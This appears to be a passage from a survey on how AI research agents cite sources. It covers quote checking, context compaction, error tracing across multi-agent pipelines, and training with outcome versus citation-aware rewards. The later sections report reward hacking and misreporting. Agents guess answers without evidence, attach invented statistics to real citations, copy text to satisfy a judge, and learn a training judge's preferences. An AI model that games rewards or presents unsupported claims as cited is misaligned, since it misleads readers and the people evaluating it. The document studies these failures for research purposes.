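Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured citations directly while varying how much of each source a model could see. The model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters and runs on a laptop. It wrote cited briefs on 63 topics taken from research papers, whose reference lists served as a guide to what a good brief should cite. The model saw the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. The sources came from a search in half of the runs and from the paper's reference list in the other half.

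Chaganti defines faithfulness as the share of cited claims that their source supports. Lengthening the source text from 400 to 1,500 characters raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58 for sources found by search and from 0.37 to 0.58 for sources from the reference list. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. Luna's median search extract is 585 characters, which falls in that range, though a much stronger model may cope better with so little text.

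With sources found by search, coverage rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Chaganti calculates coverage by multiplying faithfulness by the share of the reference list that the brief cites, so a brief scores well only if it cites the right papers and represents them correctly. The search found 43% of the papers on the reference lists, and the model cited more than nine tenths of those. Showing the model more of each paper could not add the papers that the search had missed.

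A second checking model confirmed the rise in faithfulness, although the two checkers disagreed on a quarter of the claims. The study used one small model and one random seed. Even the longest extracts were only about 250 words, so it did not test reading whole papers. Every extract started at the beginning of the paper, so the benefit may come from seeing more of the abstract rather than from having more text. Chaganti cites earlier work in which replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse, because the relevant passage was harder to pick out.

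This measure of faithfulness would miss most claim smoothing because the main checking model compares a claim with one passage of the source at a time and keeps the best match. The claim that the supplement reduces colds by 30% would pass because one sentence on the page supports it, even if the next sentence says everyone in the trial was a marathon runner.

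## Quotes, notes and summaries: how evidence reaches the written answer

An agent can open the right page and still lose the evidence before it writes its answer. The evidence may reach the answer through stored quotes, another model's summary or another agent's notes, and software can check different things depending on which of these is used.

| How the evidence travels | What software can check | What can get lost |
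|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Whether the words occur on the page | The text around the quote |
| Full history in the context | Whether the agent retrieved the cited page | Older pages, once the context fills up |
| Page summaries by another model | Which page each summary came from | Conditions, exceptions and exact figures |
| Research notes passed between agents | Whether each citation points to a retrieved page | Details, and the link between a claim and its source |

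### Quotes inside the answer

WebGPT collects quotes first and then writes an answer from them. DeepMind's GopherCite writes its answer first and then looks for a quote to fit it. Its output is a single string containing a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, in that order, separated by special characters. For a question about Scooby-Doo, it wrote "A Great Dane dog" and then quoted a list of the cartoon's characters. This order lets researchers give the model a claim from elsewhere and have it continue with evidence.

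Menick and colleagues kept GopherCite's quotes exact by restricting what the model could write. While the model writes a quote, the software rules out every next token that would depart from the source. If the page contains "adapted from the wild bezoar ibex" and the model has written "adapted from the wild", it can only continue with "bezoar". WebGPT's software, by contrast, rejects a misquotation only after the model has written it. Even without the token restriction, the largest GopherCite model copied perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

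An exact quote can still be poor evidence. Raters called an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. When the researchers prompted the original Gopher model to add exact quotes, with no further training, 20.7% of its answers to ELI5 questions were both plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% for answers where software attached the passage with the most similar wording.

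Training and rejection sampling raised GopherCite's score to 66.9% on 121 ELI5 questions. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, it scored 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had picked from Wikipedia. These results date from 2022. The questions were easier than average to answer with a source, and for ELI5, the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit reply contained a link.

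The two ratings could differ. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that made the same claim. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. GopherCite used only one quote per answer, so it could not combine evidence from two pages.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) applies the same restriction to longer answers with a method called *FullCite*. The model must follow every claim with a document number and an exact quote, and the software tracks whether it is writing a claim, a number or a quote.

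### Pointing to a passage

A model can point to a passage instead of copying it. Anthropic's *Citations* page describes such a feature for Claude. The software divides each document into sentences. As Claude writes, it inserts pointers to one or more consecutive sentences in the document, and the software converts each pointer into the quoted text and its location. The location is a range of characters in a plain text document or a range of pages in a PDF. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, its citation contains the first sentence and the character positions 0 to 20.

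Claude can't misquote a document this way, because the software extracts the quoted text. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that the pointers would be valid. It also said there, without giving figures, that the feature was significantly more likely than a prompt asking for quotes to cite the most relevant passages.

A valid pointer may still lead to a sentence that does not support the claim, and some claims may have no pointer. Anthropic advises developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has a citation, because the software does not guarantee one. Claude also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text, the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document, or images, so it could take a number from a chart without being able to cite the chart.

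By default, the smallest unit Claude can cite is a sentence, so it can't cut a qualification out of the middle of one. It can still leave out a qualification that comes in a later sentence, such as the one about the other crows in the earlier example. Developers can supply larger blocks, such as whole paragraphs, which would keep that sentence but give the reader more to search through. If developers have their own search tools return results in a format that Anthropic provides, Claude cites those results without special prompting.

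### Quotes that cover only part of a claim

Current models mostly quote accurately when asked, but their quotes often leave part of the claim unsupported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models the same sections of four medical guidelines and asked them 222 questions. Each model had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quote. Software checked the wording of the quotes, and a language model judged whether the quotes alone supported the whole claim. When they supported only part of it, the researchers searched the same sections for the missing evidence.

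| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Same, after adding missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Most of the quotes that fell short likewise lacked a detail included in the claim. A few claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too many patients.

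The last column shows that Opus 5 had usually read the evidence for the missing details but not quoted it. Its 37.1% is therefore not comparable with citation recall, which usually allows support from anywhere on the cited page. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support fully, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Zhang and colleagues found that telling the models to support every point of a claim helped most of them somewhat.

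The judgments seem fairly reliable, since they closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines and so knew the answers were there.

### Keeping everything in the context

An agent that keeps its full history can reread any page while it writes, so it does not have to choose quotes or drop qualifications beforehand. But it has no separate list of evidence, so unless the citations point to passages, software can check only that the agent retrieved the cited page. When several pages in the context support the same claim, the model also has to decide which to cite.

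Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied this decision by replaying saved searches. GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using a search tool. For 113 of them, the researchers found a pair of pages from the same search that appeared to support the same fact. They chose one page in each pair without checking which one GPT-5.4 had cited, and had another model write two versions of it, one in continuous prose and one with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. GPT-5.4 then wrote the final answer again from the saved history, with one version or the other replacing the original page.

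The structured version received half a citation more per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), and pages in this test averaged about three citations each. The competing page in the pair lost almost none and the total number of citations did not rise, so the extra citations may have come at the expense of other pages. The probability that an answer cited the page at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

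In one pair, both pages came from the same publisher and explained a rule that passports must be valid for six months. The page that was rewritten got no citations when it was in prose and three or four when it was in structured text.

It isn't clear whether the layout or the wording made the difference, because the two versions did not use identical sentences. Selvam and Ghosh also put the same words into a list with one sentence per row. This raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points over all pairs, but lowered it by an average of 5 points in a subset they ran twice, so a publisher could not rely on lists to win citations. The software that converts web pages to text may still affect which sources get credit, since it determines whether headings and tables are kept.

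GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Much of this gap probably exists because search engines rank better pages higher. Moving a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a further test with 56 pairs it made no difference on average.

Whether a model cites a page is partly random. When GPT-5.4 wrote an answer again from identical text, it switched between citing and not citing the page 15% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers one source to another.

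### Replacing a long history with a summary

When the history no longer fits in the context, the usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now routinely do this well before the context is full, because models use very long contexts less effectively. In *RECAP* (2026), the agent continues with the original task, the summary and its last few steps, and the prompt attributes the earlier work to "another agent".

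In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose when their history is compressed. They took 79 BrowseComp questions that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered correctly in all three runs. They stopped one run for each question a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had 12 models each compress the history to about a tenth of its length. Opus 4.8 then continued from each summary, with as many actions as the original run had left.

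The agent succeeded 52.9% of the time after the early stop, 42.6% after the middle one and 34.6% after the late one. Even with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, it answered only 62.0% of the questions. The test is harsh because it compacts histories that current models can hold in full. Even the late histories averaged only 29,300 tokens. After a late stop, the agent also had fewer actions left to find lost evidence again, which may explain part of the decline.

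Success on programming tasks showed the reverse pattern, rising from 64.0% after an early stop to 86.1% after a late one. A programming agent's work survives in the files it edited, while a search agent's evidence is mostly in its context. This suggests that saving pages to a file could help search agents. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that no method consistently beat ordinary summaries on three sets of long tasks, even when the software saved the full history to disk. Those tasks did not centre on web search, so saved pages may still be more useful to a browsing agent.

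Chen and colleagues found two common patterns in the failures. When the summary omitted something, the agent often repeated work it had already done until it ran out of actions. When the summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to answer too soon.

A citation check could miss the second pattern. Suppose an agent is looking for the mayor of the town where an inventor died. It has found two towns with the same name and does not yet know which is right. The summary mentions only one, so the agent looks up that town's mayor and cites the town's website. The website supports the claim about who was mayor, but the town may be the wrong one.

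*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 compaction prompts, most of which call for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no support in the agent's tool outputs. After compaction, the agent could not tell its own earlier plan from an established fact. The paper proposes splitting each summary into entries, checking the tool outputs for evidence supporting each one, and deleting those without any.

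Software can do this only if it keeps the original outputs. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the summary alone.

An agent can also record its doubts explicitly. The agent in *QUEST* (2026) sorts what it has learned into three groups and marks some claims as uncertain. If other sources contradict a claim, it marks the claim as untrusted and records why. Later searches can then try to resolve these doubts, but recording them doesn't ensure a careful report, as QUEST's smoothed claims show.

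### Testing each agent against its own inputs

In many deep research systems, some agents read and others write. Hirsch and colleagues compare this arrangement to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They examined Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a report-writing test.

In all three systems, a searcher condenses web pages, researchers write notes on them and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

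An ordinary citation check compares the finished report with the cited pages. It can show that a sentence lacks support but not which agent caused the problem. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it. Their test assumes that this material is correct, so an agent that accurately repeats a false note passes.

After dropping sentences that need no citation, a language model (GPT-5 mini) applies the test in this order:

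1. It finds every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It discards passages without citations. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these are not enough, the error is insufficient citations.

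Suppose an orchestrator receives a note with three statements: a supplement reduced colds by 30% (citing page A), all the participants were marathon runners (citing page B), and the supplement is cheap (no citation).

| The orchestrator writes | It cites | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement reduced colds by 30% in children. | A | Hallucination |
| The supplement is cheap. | A | Uncited input reliance |
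| The supplement reduced colds by 30%. | nothing | Uncited output |
| The supplement reduced colds by 30% in marathon runners. | A | Insufficient citations |

A simpler test for snippets copied from a single page is whether the full page supports them. This catches snippets that are misleading out of context.

To validate the method, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method's labels matched the final human labels for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the method and the human labels and 0.71 between the first two annotators. Because the method and the annotators disagreed this often, small differences between agents mean little.

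### Tracing an error back to its source

The tracing algorithm starts with a sentence in the final report that its cited pages do not support. It applies the local test to the orchestrator and, if it finds an error, attributes the failure to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise it identifies the agents that wrote the passages supporting the sentence and tests those agents in the same way. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. The method and the annotators chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

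One error in AI-Q began with a search tool's summary of articles about a new US Space Force office. The summary mentioned plans to put tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages did. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles about the office. The orchestrator agent kept the links and repeated the claim in more cautious words. Both agents had followed their inputs, so the algorithm attributed the error to the search tool.

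In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including the commands to type, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator kept the citation but replaced the commands, the details a reader could most easily have checked, with a vague description.

### Which agents made mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues tested up to 200 sentences or snippets per agent, from reports on 20 questions. The table leaves out AI-Q's planner and MS-Agent's snippets.

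| System | Output | Model or tool | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Snippets from one page | Tavily search | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of several pages | Tavily search | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator's report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
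| MS-Agent | Reporter's draft | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator's edits | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator's report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Outputs that condense a single page have by far the fewest mistakes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a snippet belongs to one known page and so can't have a citation error. But 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's research notes were hallucinations, so over half of the sentences tested in those notes went beyond what the researcher had read.

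The most difficult role is harder to identify, because AI-Q and MS-Agent give their orchestrators stronger models than their researchers. AI-Q's researcher might do much better with GPT-5.2. In TrajectoryKit, where every agent uses the same small model, the orchestrator did worst. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that the type of error depends more on the model than on the agent's position. Even so, the weakest model in MS-Agent made the fewest mistakes, which suggests that summarising one page is easier.

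Of the errors traced in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator and only 14.8% with the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing algorithm works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so when both agents get a sentence wrong, it attributes the error to the orchestrator alone.

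About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. For example, it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and dropped the link to the letter. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors began with the orchestrator and the rest with the reporter. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator caused all the errors traced in its reports, often by attaching an invented statistic to a real source.

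### Removing the notes

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately. AI-Q's researcher agents already followed their notes with snippets from the pages they cited. The first change deleted the notes, leaving the orchestrator with only the snippets. The second kept the notes and instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
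|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over 50 questions. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of the recall scores, so they could easily be due to chance. The evidence that snippets improved precision is stronger but not conclusive. Every version answered the same questions, so comparing the scores question by question could give a clearer result.

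Deleting the notes had little effect on the quality score of the orchestrator's report. But the notes came from a small model that often went beyond its sources, and notes from a stronger model might be worth keeping. Hirsch and colleagues leave a test with the same model in every role to future work.

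## What agents learn when only the final answer is rewarded

WebGPT's reward model depended on thousands of hours of comparisons by people who saw each answer's references. Since 2025, many open agents have learned from an outcome reward, which scores the final answer without requiring a person to read it but does not take into account the evidence behind it.

Rewarding only the final answer is attractive because the agent can work out its own way of searching. Earlier search agents mostly followed hand-written prompts or imitated example searches, and Lin and colleagues argue that this limited the agents' ability to discover better strategies.

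### The Search-R1 recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set out what became the standard method. A short prompt tells the model to reason first and then write either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. After a query, the software searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts three passages into the text, and lets the model continue. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a note that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. The run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions.

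The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" earns 1 and "a city in France" earns 0. Jin and colleagues chose not to use a learned reward model, partly because it takes more compute and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

The text of a run mixes the model's own words with retrieved passages. Reinforcement learning normally raises the probability of every token in a successful run, so it would also train the model to write the Wikipedia passages it had just read. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved text, so training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote. In a seven-billion-parameter model, masking raised the average score on seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431.

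That 0.431 compares with 0.304 for the same family of models with a single search and no training, and 0.276 for a model trained the same way without search. The model learned to search more often as training went on, without being shown how to search. In the same month, *ReSearch* (2025) described a similar method that also used no examples of reasoning steps.

The recipe does not include citations. Search-R1's prompt asks for the answer "without detailed illustrations", so there is no explanation to attach a citation to. Agents trained mainly on short answers seem to omit citations even when the task changes. In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), five such open research agents, including Search-R1 and Tongyi DeepResearch, wrote full reports on scientific questions, and none cited its sources. Tongyi DeepResearch still scored 89.5 out of 100 for covering the expected content, although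 its reports gave readers no citations to check.

### Why shortcuts earn full marks

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the question about who was mayor of the town where an inventor died. In the first, it guesses the right name from memory. In the second, it finds the mayor but never checks the inventor. In the third, it documents every step, and in the fourth, it gives the wrong name. The first three attempts receive a reward of 1 and the last receives 0. Under GRPO, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58, so training encourages the guess as much as the documented search.

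In practice, guessing can earn more reward than checking every clue, because long searches are risky. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 0 to any attempt that exceeded its limit on text or tool calls. An agent that checks every clue is more likely to exceed such a limit than one that stops at the first plausible name.

One training question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. It leads through a hospital, a city of stone buildings, a bus station and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with outcome rewards found the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", but without identifying the charity or the hospital. In its reasoning, it wondered whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, when it was in fact Kingston.

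This answer would probably pass an ordinary citation check. Each factual sentence in the explanation links to a relevant Wikipedia article, so citation recall and precision could both be 100%. But those sentences only describe the road, and the agent cited nothing to show that it was the road in the question. It also made no claim about whether it was the right road that a checker could test.

The same habit fails on harder questions. One BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent trained with outcome rewards settled on the columnist David Ignatius without connecting him to the spy. It cited Wikipedia for his nationality and answered "American", but the correct answer is "Australian".

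### Checking the facts behind an answer

Zhang and colleagues designed a reward that also depends on the evidence, which they call a citation-aware rubric reward. The rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer, comes from the question itself, because a question with several steps already contains the facts that a careful agent should establish.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and puts placeholders where the agent will have to find a name. Suppose the question is: "An inventor who trained under a clockmaker patented a folding bicycle and died in a town that opened a bridge in 1931. Who was the town's mayor that year?" The facts are:

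1. [Inventor] patented a folding bicycle.
2. [Inventor] trained under [clockmaker].
3. [Inventor] died in [town].
4. [Town] opened a bridge in 1931.
5. [Mayor] was mayor of [town] in 1931.

After each attempt, a second language model acts as judge.

- **Names.** The judge looks in the final response for the name behind each placeholder. A fact goes forward only if the response names everyone and everything in it.
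- **Support.** The software collects what the agent saw of the pages it cited, including search snippets, opened text and keyword matches. The judge decides whether this material fully supports each fact, with the names filled in.
- **Connection.** The software starts from the answer and follows shared names from fact to fact. It counts only the facts it can reach.

The last check stops an agent from collecting easy facts unrelated to its answer. Suppose the agent finds a mayor and a town with a bridge from 1931, and also finds an inventor who patented a folding bicycle and trained under a clockmaker. If it has no evidence that the inventor died in the town, the facts about the inventor (1 and 2) are true but do not lead to the mayor. Only the facts about the town and the mayor (4 and 5) count, so the attempt scores 2 out of 5.

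The support check tests whether the cited pages, taken together, support a fact. It doesn't test whether each citation is next to the right sentence, so an agent could attach its links to the wrong claims and still score 5 out of 5.

### The mixed reward

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO:

reward = (1 − α) × C + α × C × (F / F<sub>max</sub>).

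C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. F is the share of facts that pass all three checks, F<sub>max</sub> is the highest F among the attempts at the same question, and α is the weight on evidence, set to 0.3.

For example, in a group of three attempts, the first is correct and satisfies two of the five facts, the second is correct and satisfies all five, and the third is wrong. The first earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and the second earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

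| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 of 5 facts | 1 | +0.71 | 0.82 | +0.49 |
| Correct, 5 of 5 facts | 1 | +0.71 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.39 |

The mixed reward reinforces the full search almost twice as strongly as the partial one. The two rewards differ more when every attempt is correct. If the group contained only the first two attempts, the model would learn nothing from the outcome reward, while the mixed reward would give the full search +1 and the partial search −1.

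The formula divides by the best score in the group, so an attempt can receive the full reward with little evidence. For example, if no attempt satisfies more than two facts, a correct attempt that satisfies two receives a reward of 1.

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however well the agent documented it. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding evidence in wrong answers, using a model with four billion parameters. Its BrowseComp accuracy was 13.3%, down from 17.5% when wrong answers got 0 and slightly below the 14.1% it scored before any reinforcement learning. When few attempts in a group are correct, a well-documented wrong one can score above the group's average, and training then encourages it. In a comparison of weights for the evidence reward, the small model did worse at 0.5 than at 0.3 on all four tests, perhaps because gathering evidence distracted it from finding the answer.

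### Accuracy and evidence after training

The models first imitated 832 successful searches by a larger model, GLM-4.6. They then practised on 2,234 artificial questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
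|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Imitation, then mixed reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 49.7% in the same paper, so the comparison between training methods is more informative than the scores. Outcome rewards helped at the length used in training, but left the model slightly worse than imitation alone when it was allowed to run longer. An agent that has learned to stop early gains little from a higher limit. The mixed reward beat the outcome reward at both lengths, for both model sizes, and on all four tests. Zhang and colleagues report only one trained model for each setting, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

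The agents' behaviour during training fits this explanation. With either reward, they first made fewer tool calls as they learned to stay within the limits. After this drop, the number kept rising under the mixed reward, but under the outcome reward it rose slightly and then kept falling.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the evidence on BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30-billion-parameter model had solved. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

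| Training | Pages cited | Facts fully named | Also supported | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Imitation, then mixed reward | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Outcome rewards made the evidence worse even where the answers were right. The model named fewer facts, and the share of those facts that its cited pages did not support rose from 23% to 29%. The mixed reward lowered that share to 20%. This improvement is less surprising, since the mixed reward directly rewards what the table measures, but neither of the other two models was trained on this score. Even the best model connected only about half of the facts to its answer.

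The mixed reward also did not stop the agent from citing a page that didn't fully match the question. On the question about the spy, the agent took 54 rounds, identified the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, and correctly answered "Australian". In the question, the spy's husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the agent's source described a meeting with an old acquaintance. The agent noted the difference in its reasoning and cited the page anyway. Its answer also does not address a clue that the couple's child had pleaded not guilty. Zhang and colleagues present this run as a complete solution.

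The training carried over to longer writing in some respects. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30-billion-parameter model's reports scored 42.0 with the mixed reward, 39.3 with the outcome reward and 37.5 with imitation alone. These scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, readability and following instructions, but not the quality of the reports' citations.

### Questions that can be answered without the evidence

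An agent can take a shortcut only if the question allows one, and artificial training questions often do. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, examined the questions produced by an earlier method, Dr. Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions from a Wikipedia passage and a second copy learns to answer them. The first copy's reward depends on how difficult its questions are for the second.

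Qian and colleagues reproduced the method with two models and examined the questions labelled as needing several steps. One model had written nearly all of its questions without searching, and the starting passage already contained the answer to 96% of them. The other had written 85% of its questions without searching, and the starting passage contained the answer to 84% of them. A question can be hard for a weak model and still need only one page, so difficulty doesn't reliably show that an agent must combine evidence.

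Their replacement rewards the writer for questions that need all of their evidence. It measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answer when given every relevant passage, then subtracts the highest probability the model assigns with less evidence, such as no passages, the starting passage alone, or any other single passage. The calculation uses average log-probabilities per token. If one passage is enough to answer the question, the difference is close to zero and the writer gets almost no reward.

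In a sample of 100 questions from each method, a judge found that a single passage was enough to answer 88% of Dr. Zero's questions and 5% of Dr. Free's. This comparison is biased towards Dr. Free, because its reward penalises the shortcuts the judge looked for. But agents trained on Dr. Free's questions also did better on independent tests. With a three-billion-parameter model, the score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, rose from 0.091 to 0.172.

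The agents that answered these questions were still trained on outcome rewards alone. Better questions make it harder to reach the right answer without the evidence, but this training still doesn't reward the agent for citing it.

### Rewarding a long report

Search-R1 and the mixed reward both need a short reference answer, which a request for a literature review does not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may not carry over directly to open-ended questions, whose requirements are often unstated. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an eight-billion-parameter model, on open-ended questions by having other models write the rubrics.

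DR Tulu first imitated about 16,000 example runs, most of them by GPT-5. For reinforcement learning, software searched the web or a collection of papers for each question, and a language model used the results to write a first set of criteria. The search made the criteria more specific. Of the criteria written after a search, 56% stated a particular fact the report should contain, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. A vague criterion, such as "discuss benchmarks", is easy to satisfy with a superficial or invented sentence.

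The rubric then changes during training. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and GPT-4.1 compares them and writes new criteria for strengths and faults that the existing ones miss. The software scores every attempt and discards any new criterion on which all eight score the same, since it doesn't help separate good attempts from bad. Of the remaining criteria, it keeps up to five on which the attempts' scores differ most. Updating the rubric this way raised the average score on long-form tests by up to two points compared with a fixed rubric.

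A separate reward covers citations. For each claim, a judge gives a support score of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited extracts support it fully, partly or not at all. It also gives a relevance score of 1 or 0. The claim's score combines these two numbers as F1 combines recall and precision, or is 0 if both are 0. An uncited claim scores 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The total is

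citation reward = 0.6 × the average claim score + 0.4 × the share of cited extracts that exist.

Suppose a report makes four claims. Its citations fully support the first, which scores 1, and partly support the second, which scores 0.67. The third needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The fourth doesn't need one, so it scores 1. The average is 0.67, and if all the citations point to real extracts, the reward is 0.80. A report whose citations all pointed to real extracts but supported none of its claims could still earn 0.4.

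After reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on a test of scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall on the same test. The two systems' scores are not quite comparable, because DR Tulu cites particular extracts and OpenAI's system cites whole pages.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They later noticed that citation quality was falling and restored the reward for the last 650 steps. In a separate experiment, they continued from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward, and the average scores were almost the same, at 60.6 and 61.2.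 They conclude that the rubrics produced most of the gains. That may be true of overall quality, but the experiment ended long before they restored the reward in the main run, and citation quality seems to hold for a while without the reward before it declines.

### Gaming a reward that a model scores

Jin and colleagues' exact-match reward has one clear advantage over rewards that rely on a language model to judge the evidence. An agent can earn the exact-match reward by guessing, but it can't raise its score with persuasive wording. When a language model judges the evidence, the agent can also learn what that model tends to score highly.

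DR Tulu found one such trick, in which some attempts copied retrieved text word for word, making the citations almost certain to match their sources. GPT-4.1, which updates the rubric, is given the attempts and can add a criterion that penalises copying. In a small experiment with a single question, it also added criteria against irrelevant computer code after the model being trained unexpectedly started to include it in answers. The method can respond to a trick only after some attempts have used it and GPT-4.1 detects it.

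An agent could also raise its score by citing a huge number of pages, because Zhang and colleagues' judge pools the cited pages and each extra page is another chance of support. They therefore count at most 20 cited pages per answer. The cap does not discourage padding below that number, and they did not test what happens without it. Their trained agent cited only 4.3 pages on average in the comparison above, so it does not seem to have relied on padding.

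The connection check mattered more. Without it, the small model learned to satisfy criteria about isolated facts unrelated to its answer, and its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

The judge seems fairly accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked its decisions on ten runs and agreed with 97.7% of those about names and 95.1% of those about support. But the runs came from the model before reinforcement learning, so it had not had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Checking runs from the end of training would be a better test.

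A high training reward can be misleading. When Shao and colleagues trained a version of their model without the imitation stage, it earned a higher training reward than the version with that stage but did much worse on outside tests. They suggest that it may have learned to satisfy GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, whose preferences the judges in the outside tests did not share.

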